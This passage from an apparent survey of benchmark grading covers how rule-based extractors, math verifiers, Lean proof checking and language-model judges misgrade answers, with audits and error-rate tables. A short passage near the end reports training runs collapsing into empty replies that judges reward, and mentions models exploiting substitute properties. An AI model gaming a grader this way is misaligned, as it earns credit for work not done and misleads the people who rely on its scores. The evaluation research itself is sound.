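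Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples from a leaderboard the company ran for openly available models. The grader required every reply to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A model that wrote "So it's" and then the right fraction got no credit. The parser read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0, and the comparison step rejected 0.333333 for 1/3. Hugging Face then switched to a new library, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually box their answers, which the old grader couldn't parse.

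Sometimes the grader extracts an answer other than the one the model gave. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a script for grading arithmetic in several languages that takes the last number after a fixed phrase and assumes that a point marks decimals. In German a point separates thousands, so the script would read 1.000, meaning one thousand, as 1. *LogicSkills* (2026) used a language model as the extractor and checked 100 of its extractions, mostly with a second model. The check confirmed one clear error, in which the tested model revised part of its answer midway and the extractor kept the old version.

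Lenient extraction can also cause false acceptances. A grader that only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the reply will accept 100 when the correct answer is 10. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, avoids this by matching whole words only.

### The same replies, scored three ways

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how much extraction and comparison can affect scores. It scores 4,000 replies by the model Qwen3-8B to the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the model had learned in training to box its answers. The last column gives the model's scores after further training that made its replies shorter and plainer.

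| Scorer | Where it looks | How it compares | Original model | After further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | "Answer:" line | characters | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| B | "Answer:" line or box | characters | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| C | Math-Verify's default | algebra | 96.35% | 93.00% |

Having the scorer also look for answers in the box raises the original model's accuracy by 59.6 points, and comparing answers by algebra adds another 18.2. The training appears to raise accuracy by 66 points under scorer A but to lower it by 3 under scorer C. Most of that drop is an artefact, because Math-Verify by default missed some answers on the "Answer:" line. Under a fourth scorer, which also reads that line, the two versions of the model score within a point of each other.

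Scorer C's results are the most credible here, but algebraic comparison is too lenient for some questions. It accepts x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)², so a model asked to factor x² − 2x + 1 could pass by copying the expression back.

These faults do more harm because they lower some models' scores more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) measured the loss for 36 models on 15 tasks, using a grader that looked for the words "Final answer:". On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points and ranked about 18 places too low, while Gemma-3 27B lost nothing. On open mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, nearly all because the grader failed to extract its answers. On questions about a given passage, Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points. The grader extracted those answers but failed to match them with the reference, often because they were too wordy.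 The study treated a language model's verdicts as correct, and that model agreed with people on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) confirms part of this with human grading. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma-3-27B ranked above Qwen-3-32B when pattern matching extracted the answers, but below it when humans graded them.

### An audit of four verifiers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) presents a way to test verifiers without having anyone mark answers. Xin rewrites a reference answer without changing its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or by replacing \frac with \dfrac, which prints the same fraction in a larger size. The verifier then compares the rewritten answer with the original. Every rejection is a false rejection, because the rewritten answer is still correct. Changes that alter the meaning, such as adding one to a number, test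 for false acceptances in the same way.

The audit used 4,990 reference answers. Existing collections supplied 2,990, and Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals were too rare in the collections to test properly. The audit applied 43 kinds of rewriting, in 14 categories, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. Two of the verifiers are configurations of Math-Verify, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions. The third is a normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics models, which cleans up both answers and compares the characters. The fourth is a cascade that compares characters, then numbers, then uses the Python library SymPy to compare algebraic expressions.

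Xin scores each verifier only on the categories that it claims to handle, and counts crashes and timeouts separately from rejections:

| Verifier | Correct answers tested | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

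The cascade never rejected a correct answer when it reached a verdict, but it crashed on every set. Counting crashes as rejections would make it look too strict on correct answers and perfect on wrong ones, since a program that always crashes never accepts anything.

The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of all pairs. Xin's counts imply that nearly half of these disagreements concern forms that the plain-expression configuration isn't meant to handle. But even on the forms that both are meant to handle, they disagreed on about 36% of pairs. The choice of configuration can therefore change a paper's results a great deal, and a paper that names only Math-Verify omits that choice. The acceptance rate for boxed answers, the format ChomskyBench specifies, ranged from 0% with the normaliser to 75.1% with Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration.

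Whitespace and punctuation were the most common cause of failure for three of the four verifiers and caused 93.0% of failures in the LaTeX configuration. That configuration accepts \frac{1}{2} but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin concludes that the main problem is string cleanup, not parsing difficult mathematics, which would make it easy to fix.

The 93.0% partly reflects the design of the audit, because half of the test pairs were changes to whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, so a benchmark with many sets among its answers would be affected just as much. Xin writes that the order of the verifiers stays the same without the synthetic answers, but the top two change places, with the cascade at 88.3% and the normaliser at 87.8%. As Xin acknowledges, real models don't produce these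 variants at equal rates, so the percentages can't be read as losses on a benchmark.

### A tolerance that depends on size

The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. When it compares numbers, it allows a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepts an answer x for a reference r if

|x − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|.

The allowed error grows with the reference answer. It is 1 for a reference of 10,000, so 10,001 passes, but 0.1 for a reference of 1,000, so 1,001 fails. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% therefore depends only on the share of references in the test that were 10,000 or more.

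A tolerance is useful for rounded decimals, such as 0.33333 for 1/3, but makes no sense for counts. If a question asks how many steps a machine takes before it halts, and the answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong. With a fixed absolute tolerance of 0.0001, the grader would reject 10,001, but if the correct answer were 0.0001, it would accept 0.00001, which is ten times too small. Setting the tolerance for each question is safer. *TimeWarp* requires exact equality unless the task states a tolerance.

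### Error rates on real answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on models' answers to mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was above 99% for all three. Recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, averaged 86%, so the false rejection rate β was about 14%. Recall fell to 78% on a difficult set of problems, and Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers to general science questions.

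Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are harder to compare. This shrinks the measured differences between models. Suppose one model is right 50% of the time and the verifier accepts 98% of its correct answers, while another is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 92%. If it accepts no wrong answers, the models score 49% and 73.6%, so the 30-point gap shrinks to about 25.

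Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, report a much larger figure: 38.5% of the answers a common verifier had rejected were correct. They had two language models recheck 226,000 rejected boxed answers, and both models judged 87,000 of them correct. A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 found only one mistake. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 38.5% as a share of all the model's responses. The dataset has over 250,000 problems and the team generated four answers to each, so the wrongly rejected answers make up less than 9% of the total. If nearly all the answers outside the 226,000 passed, β was about 10%, roughly in line with the results of Huang and colleagues.

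The most common cause in this study was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting came second and differences in notation third, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality. Whitespace mattered less here than in Xin's audit, probably because real models rarely add a stray full stop inside the box.

Graders of web agents can also reject successful runs. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review every run by GPT 5.5 that an automatic evaluator had marked as failed, in four settings of 165 tasks each. The evaluator had rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successful runs. In one pair of settings, raising the agent's step limit from 15 to 25 seemed to reduce its successes from 49 to 43, but after the review the counts were 58 and 57. The reviewers didn't recheck the runs that had passed, so the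 false acceptance rate is unknown.

### Should a format error count as a wrong answer?

Some of these rejections are arguably fair. If the prompt asks for a boxed answer and the model leaves out the box, it has failed to follow an instruction, and a program that depended on the box would have failed too. Benchmark builders disagree about whether the model should lose the mark.

The software company ServiceNow uses strict grading in its revision of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, each task now states the required format and the grader requires an exact match. For example, one task asks for the number of successful orders in each month as a list of objects with a "month" and a "count". Such lists are written in JSON, a text format, and ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* says that modern models rarely have trouble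 producing valid JSON. The grader still accepts harmless differences, such as "Jan" for "January", and prints the answer before and after normalisation so that a person can see what it compared. *WebArena Verified* reports that false rejections of a baseline agent fell by about 11%, though the team had also corrected reference answers and unclear instructions.

Strict answer formats can change what a benchmark measures. In one WebArena task, the agent originally had to identify the main criticisms of a product. ServiceNow changed the task so that the agent has to list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check the new answer exactly, but the agent no longer has to work out what the customers disliked.

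By contrast, *EuroLLM-22B* argues that formatting should have its own tests and that differences as minor as bold type shouldn't affect other scores. MedVision, a benchmark in which models measure things in medical images, reports results in two ways. In the first, an answer counts only if it appears between a pair of answer tags. In the second, described in its section *LLM-judge output parsing*, a language model looks for an answer anywhere in the reply, without seeing the image or the correct value. It has to quote the passage where it found the answer, and an ordinary program then checks that the quotation occurs in the reply and reads the number from it. This prevents the extractor from inventing a number or correcting a wrong one.

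The strict rule had rejected 23.0% of replies about tumours and 26.2% of those about angles and distances. For Llama-3.2-11B on tumours, the second method raised the "success" rate, meaning the share of replies from which the program could read an answer, from 14.5% to 97.9%. MedVision concludes that almost all of this model's failures were formatting errors, but the success rate doesn't show how many of the measurements were accurate, so the model may also be bad at measuring.

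Recent models still make format errors. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) uses problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad and compares answers line by line, so one missing line can cause all the later ones to be marked wrong. Light repairs, such as removing item labels, raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1, and never lowered a score. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B, when asked for a direct answer, usually wrote it without the required box, so strict scoring would have measured little except whether the box was there.

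Whether to count such errors depends on what the score is meant to measure. ChomskyBench is meant to measure whether models can carry out formal computations, so a missing box and a wrong number of steps are different failures, and a single percentage does not distinguish them. Publishing both scores, as MedVision does, takes little extra work. Another option is to check the format before accepting an answer and let the model correct any formatting errors. The teams that entered the linguistics challenge worked in an environment that enforced the format, and later repairs barely changed their scores.

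### Regular expressions in practice

Many extractors and some verifiers use the regular expressions of a programming language. In theory, a regular expression has to match the whole string, but the usual search function in a programming language looks for a match anywhere in the string. The expression b\*(ab\*ab\*)\* for an even number of a's matches the empty string, which every string contains, so a grader that searched with it would accept everything, even a single a. The programmer has to anchor the expression, which means requiring it to match from the first character to the last. Even an anchored expression can let an extra character through, as in the Django bug that allowed usernames to end in a line break.

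The order of alternatives in a regular expression can also change the extracted answer. In theory, 1|10 and 10|1 describe the same two strings, but JavaScript's engine tries the left alternative first, so an extractor that looks for "Answer: " followed by 1|10 would take 1 from "Answer: 10". *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching, in Rocq* notes that common regex features often have different meanings in different programming languages, so an expression that works in one may fail in another.

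Regular expressions with backreferences can describe languages that aren't regular. The backreference \1 matches a copy of whatever the first pair of parentheses matched, so (a\*b)\1 describes strings like aabaab, in which the same block appears twice. No DFA recognises this language, so a grader can't compare such expressions by converting them to minimal DFAs.

Many engines backtrack, meaning they try one way of matching and return to the last choice if it fails. This can take extremely long even for expressions that use only the textbook operators. For example, (aa\*)\*b matches any number of a's followed by a b. On a string of 30 a's without a b, a simple backtracking engine tries all 2²⁹ (536,870,912) ways of dividing the a's into groups. A DFA would read the 30 letters once and reject the string. Go, RE2 and Rust's regex library support only features that can be matched in polynomial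 time, but a grader that uses another engine needs a time limit.

### Bugs around Lean's kernel

Lean's kernel is small so that people can inspect it closely, but a proof passes through a lot of other software before reaching it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in "apply?", a command that searches Lean's library for a useful next step. In versions before 4.20.0, Lean could report success, without the usual warning, for a theorem that had not gone through the kernel's ordinary check. At least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

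By design, Lean's native_decide command requires trusting more code than the kernel. Some statements can be settled by computation, for example that two given automata agree on all strings of up to 20 letters. The kernel can do this computation itself, but slowly. With native_decide, Lean compiles the computation into machine code, runs it and accepts the result. The proof then depends on the whole compiler, which is much larger than the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

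A grader can detect this, because Lean lists the axioms on which a proof depends and native_decide adds one of its own. Schiller confirmed that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out any dependence on native_decide. Lean's community has also released a stricter checker, comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids native_decide. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend this kind of strict checking and up-to-date versions of Lean, but note that comparator misses some faults, including the one in "apply?".

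### Independent programs and verified programs

One defence against bugs is to have two people write the verifier separately and compare the results, as the ChomskyBench team did. This works to the extent that the two programs fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs for a simulated missile-defence system, which students at two universities had written independently from the same specification, and ran each on a million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Programmers evidently tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

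Xin's audit may contain an example of this. DeepSeek's normaliser and the cascade each failed on exactly 694 answers with altered whitespace or punctuation. These were probably the same answers, although the normaliser rejected them and the cascade crashed.

Two programs are still much better than one. If each is wrong on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in 10,000. Even if they failed together ten times as often, the rate would be one in 1,000, which is unlikely to affect even one task on a benchmark of 115. ChomskyBench's cross-check is therefore good evidence that its simulators are correct. It is weaker evidence for the code that reads the model's tuple and compares it with the expected one, because the team described checking only values that were supposed to agree, and a comparison function that accepted everything would pass such a test.

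A stronger defence is to prove the verifier correct. The best evidence that this works comes from compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues used random programs to find more than 325 bugs in widely used compilers. They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose central parts have a machine-checked proof of correctness. After about six years of processor time, they had found errors only in the unproved parts. In 2012, Jacques-Henri Jourdan, François Pottier and Xavier Leroy showed how to obtain a parser with a proof that it accepts exactly the strings its grammar generates, and applied the method to CompCert's own grammar. Candle, a version of the proof checker HOL Light released in 2022, has a correctness proof that extends down to the machine code.

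These proofs show that a program meets a formal specification of what it should do, but the specification itself may be wrong. Researchers have translated the official description of JavaScript's regular expressions into the proof assistant Rocq line by line, which makes the specification easy to compare with the original text. A verified parser can still receive the wrong string from an unverified extractor.

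### Known answers and deliberate errors

The most practical way to test a grader is to give it answers whose correct verdict is known. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* for 3,000 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce the behaviour of scientific software. They changed correct outputs slightly, within the allowed tolerance, and checked that the verifier still accepted them. They also introduced deliberate errors, such as a number outside the tolerance, a result for the wrong input or a missing piece of a three-dimensional shape. After some adjustments, the verifier accepted all 7,065 valid outputs and rejected all 28,808 invalid ones.

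The team then froze the verifier and tested it on 1,200 new cases. It accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. The zero errors in 28,808 trials in the first test would normally suggest a false acceptance rate below about 0.01%, but the rate on the new cases was 0.38%. The first test understated the rate because the team had adjusted the verifier on the same kinds of errors.

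Overall agreement was 99.25%, but all six false rejections were among the 24 valid geometric outputs, where the same surface had been divided into different triangles. Two of the three false acceptances were numbers off by one unit but within the relative tolerance, the same fault that Xin found in the cascade. The known answers were not completely reliable either, since people who reviewed 200 of the cases without seeing the labels disagreed with four of the labels.

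Deliberately wrong DFAs are easy to make. Switching one state between accepting and rejecting, sending one transition to a different state, or moving the start to another state always changes the language of a minimal DFA, because no two of its states are interchangeable. The two-state machine for an even number of a's has seven of these incorrect variants, and a 14-state machine over two letters has 391. Correct variants are just as easy to make, by renaming states, adding an unreachable state or splitting a state into two copies.

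A test of this kind would have exposed the gap in the validator that Shelat and colleagues used. For the language of strings without 13 a's in a row, one of the 391 variants changes the only rejecting state to an accepting one, so it accepts every string. Their validator would usually miss this error.

### An audit procedure

The following checks cover both extraction and the verifier's code:

1. For every answer, save the full reply, the extracted text, the normalised form and the verdict. Record crashes and timeouts as "no verdict", not as wrong answers.
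2. Send each reference answer through the whole grader in the format that the prompt requests. All of them should pass.
3. Rewrite the reference answers without changing their meaning, and then introduce one error into each. The first group should pass and the second should fail.
4. Fix the faults, freeze the code and its versions, and repeat step 3 with kinds of changes that nobody used before. Report the error rates separately for each type of answer.
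5. Have a person read a random sample of accepted and rejected answers from every model. A model judge can help to find suspicious rejections.
6. After any later correction, grade all the models again from the saved replies.

A larger sample in step 5 gives a tighter upper limit on the grader's error rate. If a reader finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen verdicts, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a grader with a 1% error rate would produce a sample without mistakes only about 5% of the time. With 100 verdicts, the limit is about 3%. On a benchmark the size of ChomskyBench, a person can read every answer that the grader rejected.

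## Language models as judges

Much of the evidence against rule-based verifiers comes from model judges. Huang and colleagues, for example, relied on GPT-4o's verdicts after checking 1,000 of them against human judgments and finding close agreement. But other researchers found a judge that accepts a third of the wrong answers it is given. A judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether its prompt includes the right answer.

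### With and without a reference answer

A judge gives a verdict, such as "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent", sometimes after long reasoning, and an ordinary program reads the verdict and records the score. If the judge has a reference answer, it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing; otherwise it has to solve the problem itself or find a mistake in the graded model's reasoning.

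Even a recent model can judge much less accurately without reference answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) uses questions about statistics from research on perovskite solar cells, so a program could compute the correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 4,530 answers. With the reference answers, it accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. Without them, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it had no way to check the statistics. It also accepted about 11% of the wrong ones, a rate inferred from the study's other figures.

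An average score would hide most of these errors. About 20.5% of the answers were correct, and at those error rates the judge would accept about 23%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. But almost two-fifths of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

Judges without a reference answer may also have different error rates for strong and weak models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a judge caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter, so a single pair of error rates can't describe this judge's accuracy.

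### Answers that no formal rule covers

A judge with a reference answer can recognise that "sodium chloride" and "NaCl" name the same substance, or that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same length of time. A programmer can write rules for cases like these, but can't list every way to phrase a correct answer.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares how a GPT-5.6-Sol judge and three graduate annotators graded answers from four recent models on a three-way scale. The judge agreed with the annotators on 90.1% to 93.4% of answers and ranked the models in the same order. It was slightly more lenient than the annotators, rating 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points more of each model's answers as complete, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.6-Sol's own answers.

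We can't conclude from one such difference that judges favour models from their own provider. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested for this bias and found none. Each judge agreed least with human experts when grading answers from its own provider's models.

That benchmark grades long pieces of legal research against a list of requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. A judge that wrongly fails 3% of the requirements an answer meets will therefore fail about 26% of perfect answers on a list of ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with the experts marginally more often than GPT-5.4 did, but it made more than three false rejections for every false acceptance, compared with 1.3 for GPT-5.4. The benchmark's builders therefore chose GPT-5.4 as the judge.

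A judge can also compare a formal specification with the English question it is supposed to express, which no formal rule can do because the question isn't written in a formal language.

### Error rates in mathematics and science

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report a comparison that Cai and colleagues first published in late 2025, using the competition problems in MATH-500. The survey describes the judge only as "an LLM verifier".

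| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based verifier | 0% | 10.4% |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% |

To see what these rates do to a benchmark, it helps to rearrange the formula for the expected score of a model with true accuracy p:

α + p(1 − α − β).

The grader therefore multiplies every difference between models by 1 − α − β, which is 0.896 for the rule and 0.502 for the judge. If one model is right 20% of the time and another 80%, the rule shrinks the 60-point gap to 54 points and the judge shrinks it to 30. The judge would also score the weaker model at 44%, and more than 60% of the answers it marked correct for that model would be wrong.

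*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how judges' accuracy varies by field. The model QwQ-32B answered questions from university courses and academic competitions, and experts in each subject labelled the answers as correct or incorrect. The judges saw the question, the full answer and a reference answer. Among the judges, Qwen3-14B is a general model, while xVerify-9B-C was trained specifically to compare answers.

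| Field | Share of answers that were correct | xVerify-9B-C: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: wrong answers accepted | Qwen3-14B: correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 36% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 12% | 20% |
| Physics | 88% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 14% | 1% |
| Chemistry | 34% | 96.2% | 92.6% | 9% | 4% |
| Biology | 45% | 90.0% | 84.3% | 23% | 7% |

The paper gives accuracy and recall, which are enough to calculate the other columns. Those columns show that accuracy alone is misleading. Qwen3-14B looks best in physics, but a judge that accepted every answer would be 88% accurate there, and Qwen3-14B accepted a larger share of wrong answers in physics than in mathematics. The table omits xVerify's error rates because the paper swaps the recall figures of xVerify's smallest and largest versions between two settings. The percentages also imply that the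 biology results are based on only 249 answers, although the paper describes about 1,000 questions per subject.

Current judges may well do better than these two small models, but the differences between fields are probably more lasting, because deciding whether two answers are the same is harder in some subjects than in others.

### Replies with no answer in them

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which language-model judges accepted replies with no real content. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these replies on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are old models. Gupta and Joshi also note that larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting such replies.

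A model taking a benchmark has no particular reason to submit an empty reply, though it may do so by accident when it runs out of space. In training, a model can learn that such replies earn a reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed in this way, most of them into empty outputs. A short program can stop the simplest cases by rejecting any reply without an answer of the right type before the judge sees it, but a reply in the right form can still mislead the judge by other means.

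### Nine judges with two votes

Taking a majority vote among several unreliable judges works well when the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested whether they do in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

The nine judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main experiment, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

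Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlate, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The average was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

More judges of the same kind would hardly help. However many there were, the number could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

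The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed on a label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

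People often disagree about how sentences relate, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that the judges share. The correlation could be lower for questions with a definite answer. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when judges chose the better of two responses. Agreement among several judges is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges would be.

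### Where judges do better than rules

The case for judges is strongest when the answer is a complicated mathematical object. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built PrincipiaBench, a benchmark whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. They found that the rule-based Math-Verify often failed on such answers. For example, it didn't recognise −4ni and −4in as equal when the two answers used different LaTeX for i. It also treated two equal infinite products as different because one used the letter n and the other m, and one came with a few words of introduction.

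Researchers sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and an o3 judge disagreed. Math-Verify alone had accepted half of them, and o3 alone had accepted the other half. Two people labelled each answer and agreed on 168. Of these, o3 had graded 158 correctly and Math-Verify the other 10. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, graded 92.3% of the same 168 correctly.

When o3 and Math-Verify disagree about such answers, o3 is much more likely to be right. o3's 94% and Math-Verify's 6% are not their overall accuracy rates, because the sample contains only disagreements. Math-Verify had accepted 88 wrong answers and rejected 70 correct ones, but because of the equal sampling, these counts don't show which error is more common overall.

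The same project also found that a judge's verdicts can be inconsistent. Mathematical equivalence is transitive, but when Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare eight answers in pairs, it sometimes matched A with B and B with C but not A with C. They had to add a procedure to repair these mismatches. They also removed 128 of the benchmark's 2,286 problems because the verdicts on them varied too much. Comparing minimal DFAs can't produce intransitive matches or varying verdicts.

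### Choosing the best candidate

An ordinary judge writes a single score, such as 4 out of 5, and two candidates often tie. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5, the result is 4.4. The method also uses a finer scale of 20 levels, repeats the evaluation, and splits "correct" into three criteria: whether the work meets the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs contain errors.

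One example compares two attempts to speed up a database query. The correct attempt checked that the new query returned the same results as the old one on the real database, while the wrong attempt tested only on a new database. In 100 evaluations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary five-point judge scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With averaged probabilities, the correct attempt won 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on the 20-level scale. However, the wrong attempt won the other 23 times on the 20-level scale, whereas the ordinary judge never scored it higher.

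On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the finer scale raised the accuracy of pairwise comparisons from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%, and combining the three criteria brought it to 78.3%. When the judge chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%; perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%.

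These gains are in choosing among candidates, not in certifying that one is correct. If all five attempts are wrong, the method still picks one. Repeating the evaluation removes random variation but, as Kwok and colleagues note, leaves the judge's bias unchanged, so a judge that misinterprets a requirement will do so in all 16 evaluations.

A benchmark has to mark each answer right or wrong, so a judge's scores would need a cut-off. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 180 attempts with the model gpt-5.6-luna and found that 139 of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55. These attempts included both successes and failures, so there is no obvious cut-off. The scores also don't record what the judge checked.

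Sun and colleagues propose a system that keeps such a record. Several instances of a language model list the task's requirements, propose a check for each, run the checks and review the evidence. An ordinary program then computes the verdict, so none of the models can award a pass directly. A check that fails to run never counts in the answer's favour. The system also identified incorrect solutions that had passed the benchmark's own tests.

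On 36 Terminal-Bench tasks with both successful and failed attempts, this system ranked a successful attempt first in 30. The scoring method did so in 24 with the same model and in about 28 with its best published setup. The comparison somewhat favours this system, because it can produce ties, and a task counts as solved if any attempt tied for first succeeded. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that its verdicts are not proofs. Language models still decide what the task requires and which checks are suitable, and they can miss a requirement.

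### A rule first, then a judge

The simplest combination runs a rule-based verifier on every answer and sends only the rejected ones to a judge. Suppose the rule's error rates are α₁ and β₁, and the judge's error rates on the answers it receives are α₂ and β₂. The combined rates are then

α = α₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂ and β = β₁β₂.

The combination always reduces false rejections but can only add false acceptances, so its value depends almost entirely on the judge. If the MATH-500 judge made errors at the same rates on the rejected answers, false rejections would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but false acceptances would rise from zero to 33.6%. With Claude Opus 5.5's error rates on the solar cell questions, false rejections would be about 0.2% and false acceptances about 0.1%.

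The rejected answers may be harder than average for real judges to grade. Huang and colleagues tested small judges on answers the rule had rejected. Averaged over four datasets, 84% of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B accepted were correct, and it accepted 51% of the correct ones. For a model trained specifically for verification, these figures were 90% and 86%. In the full system, adding a judge raised the share of correct answers that were accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

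A benchmark can keep the rule's guarantee by recording whether the rule or the language-model judge accepted each answer. If the rule never accepts a wrong answer, the share of answers it accepts is a lower limit on the tested model's accuracy. The combined score is usually closer to the true accuracy, but it isn't guaranteed to be a lower limit. The rule's share loses that guarantee too if the rule accepts wrong answers, as Math-Verify did 88 times on PrincipiaBench.

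### A model that writes the verifier

Another approach uses a language model to write a verifier, which then runs without the model. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with model outputs labeled correct or incorrect. A language model writes several small Python checks, looks at examples they misclassify, and revises them over 20 rounds. The final sets contain one to six functions.

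Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 100. The best result was on ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of function calls, where the revisions raised the score of a set that Gemini-3.1 Pro wrote from 55.6 to 96.4. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 4.5's set for a programming benchmark started at 37.8 and never improved.

These scores come from the labelled outputs that guided the search. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the same checks to outputs from a different model, the score of 96.4 fell to 74.3. GPT-5.4's set of checks for the same benchmark fell from 85.1 to 49.7. Claude Haiku 4.5's set also scored 49.7 on those outputs, which suggests that both sets gave almost every output the same verdict.

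The resulting program gives the same verdict every time and anyone can read it, which are advantages over a judge. But it isn't an exact verifier, because it applies a rule that happened to fit a set of examples and doesn't receive the correct answer. For a competition problem whose answer is an integer from 0 to 999, the program can check the range and perhaps some of the problem's conditions, but in general it can't confirm the answer without solving the problem. Its errors can also be systematic, like those of the substitute properties that models learn to exploit.

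### A proof checker for the proof and a judge for the statement

Judges struggle to grade long proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which draws on more than 1,000 hours of grading by experts with doctoral-level training, found that judges graded university-level proofs too leniently. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of them, while the human experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated average scores by up to 0.18 in abstract areas of mathematics.

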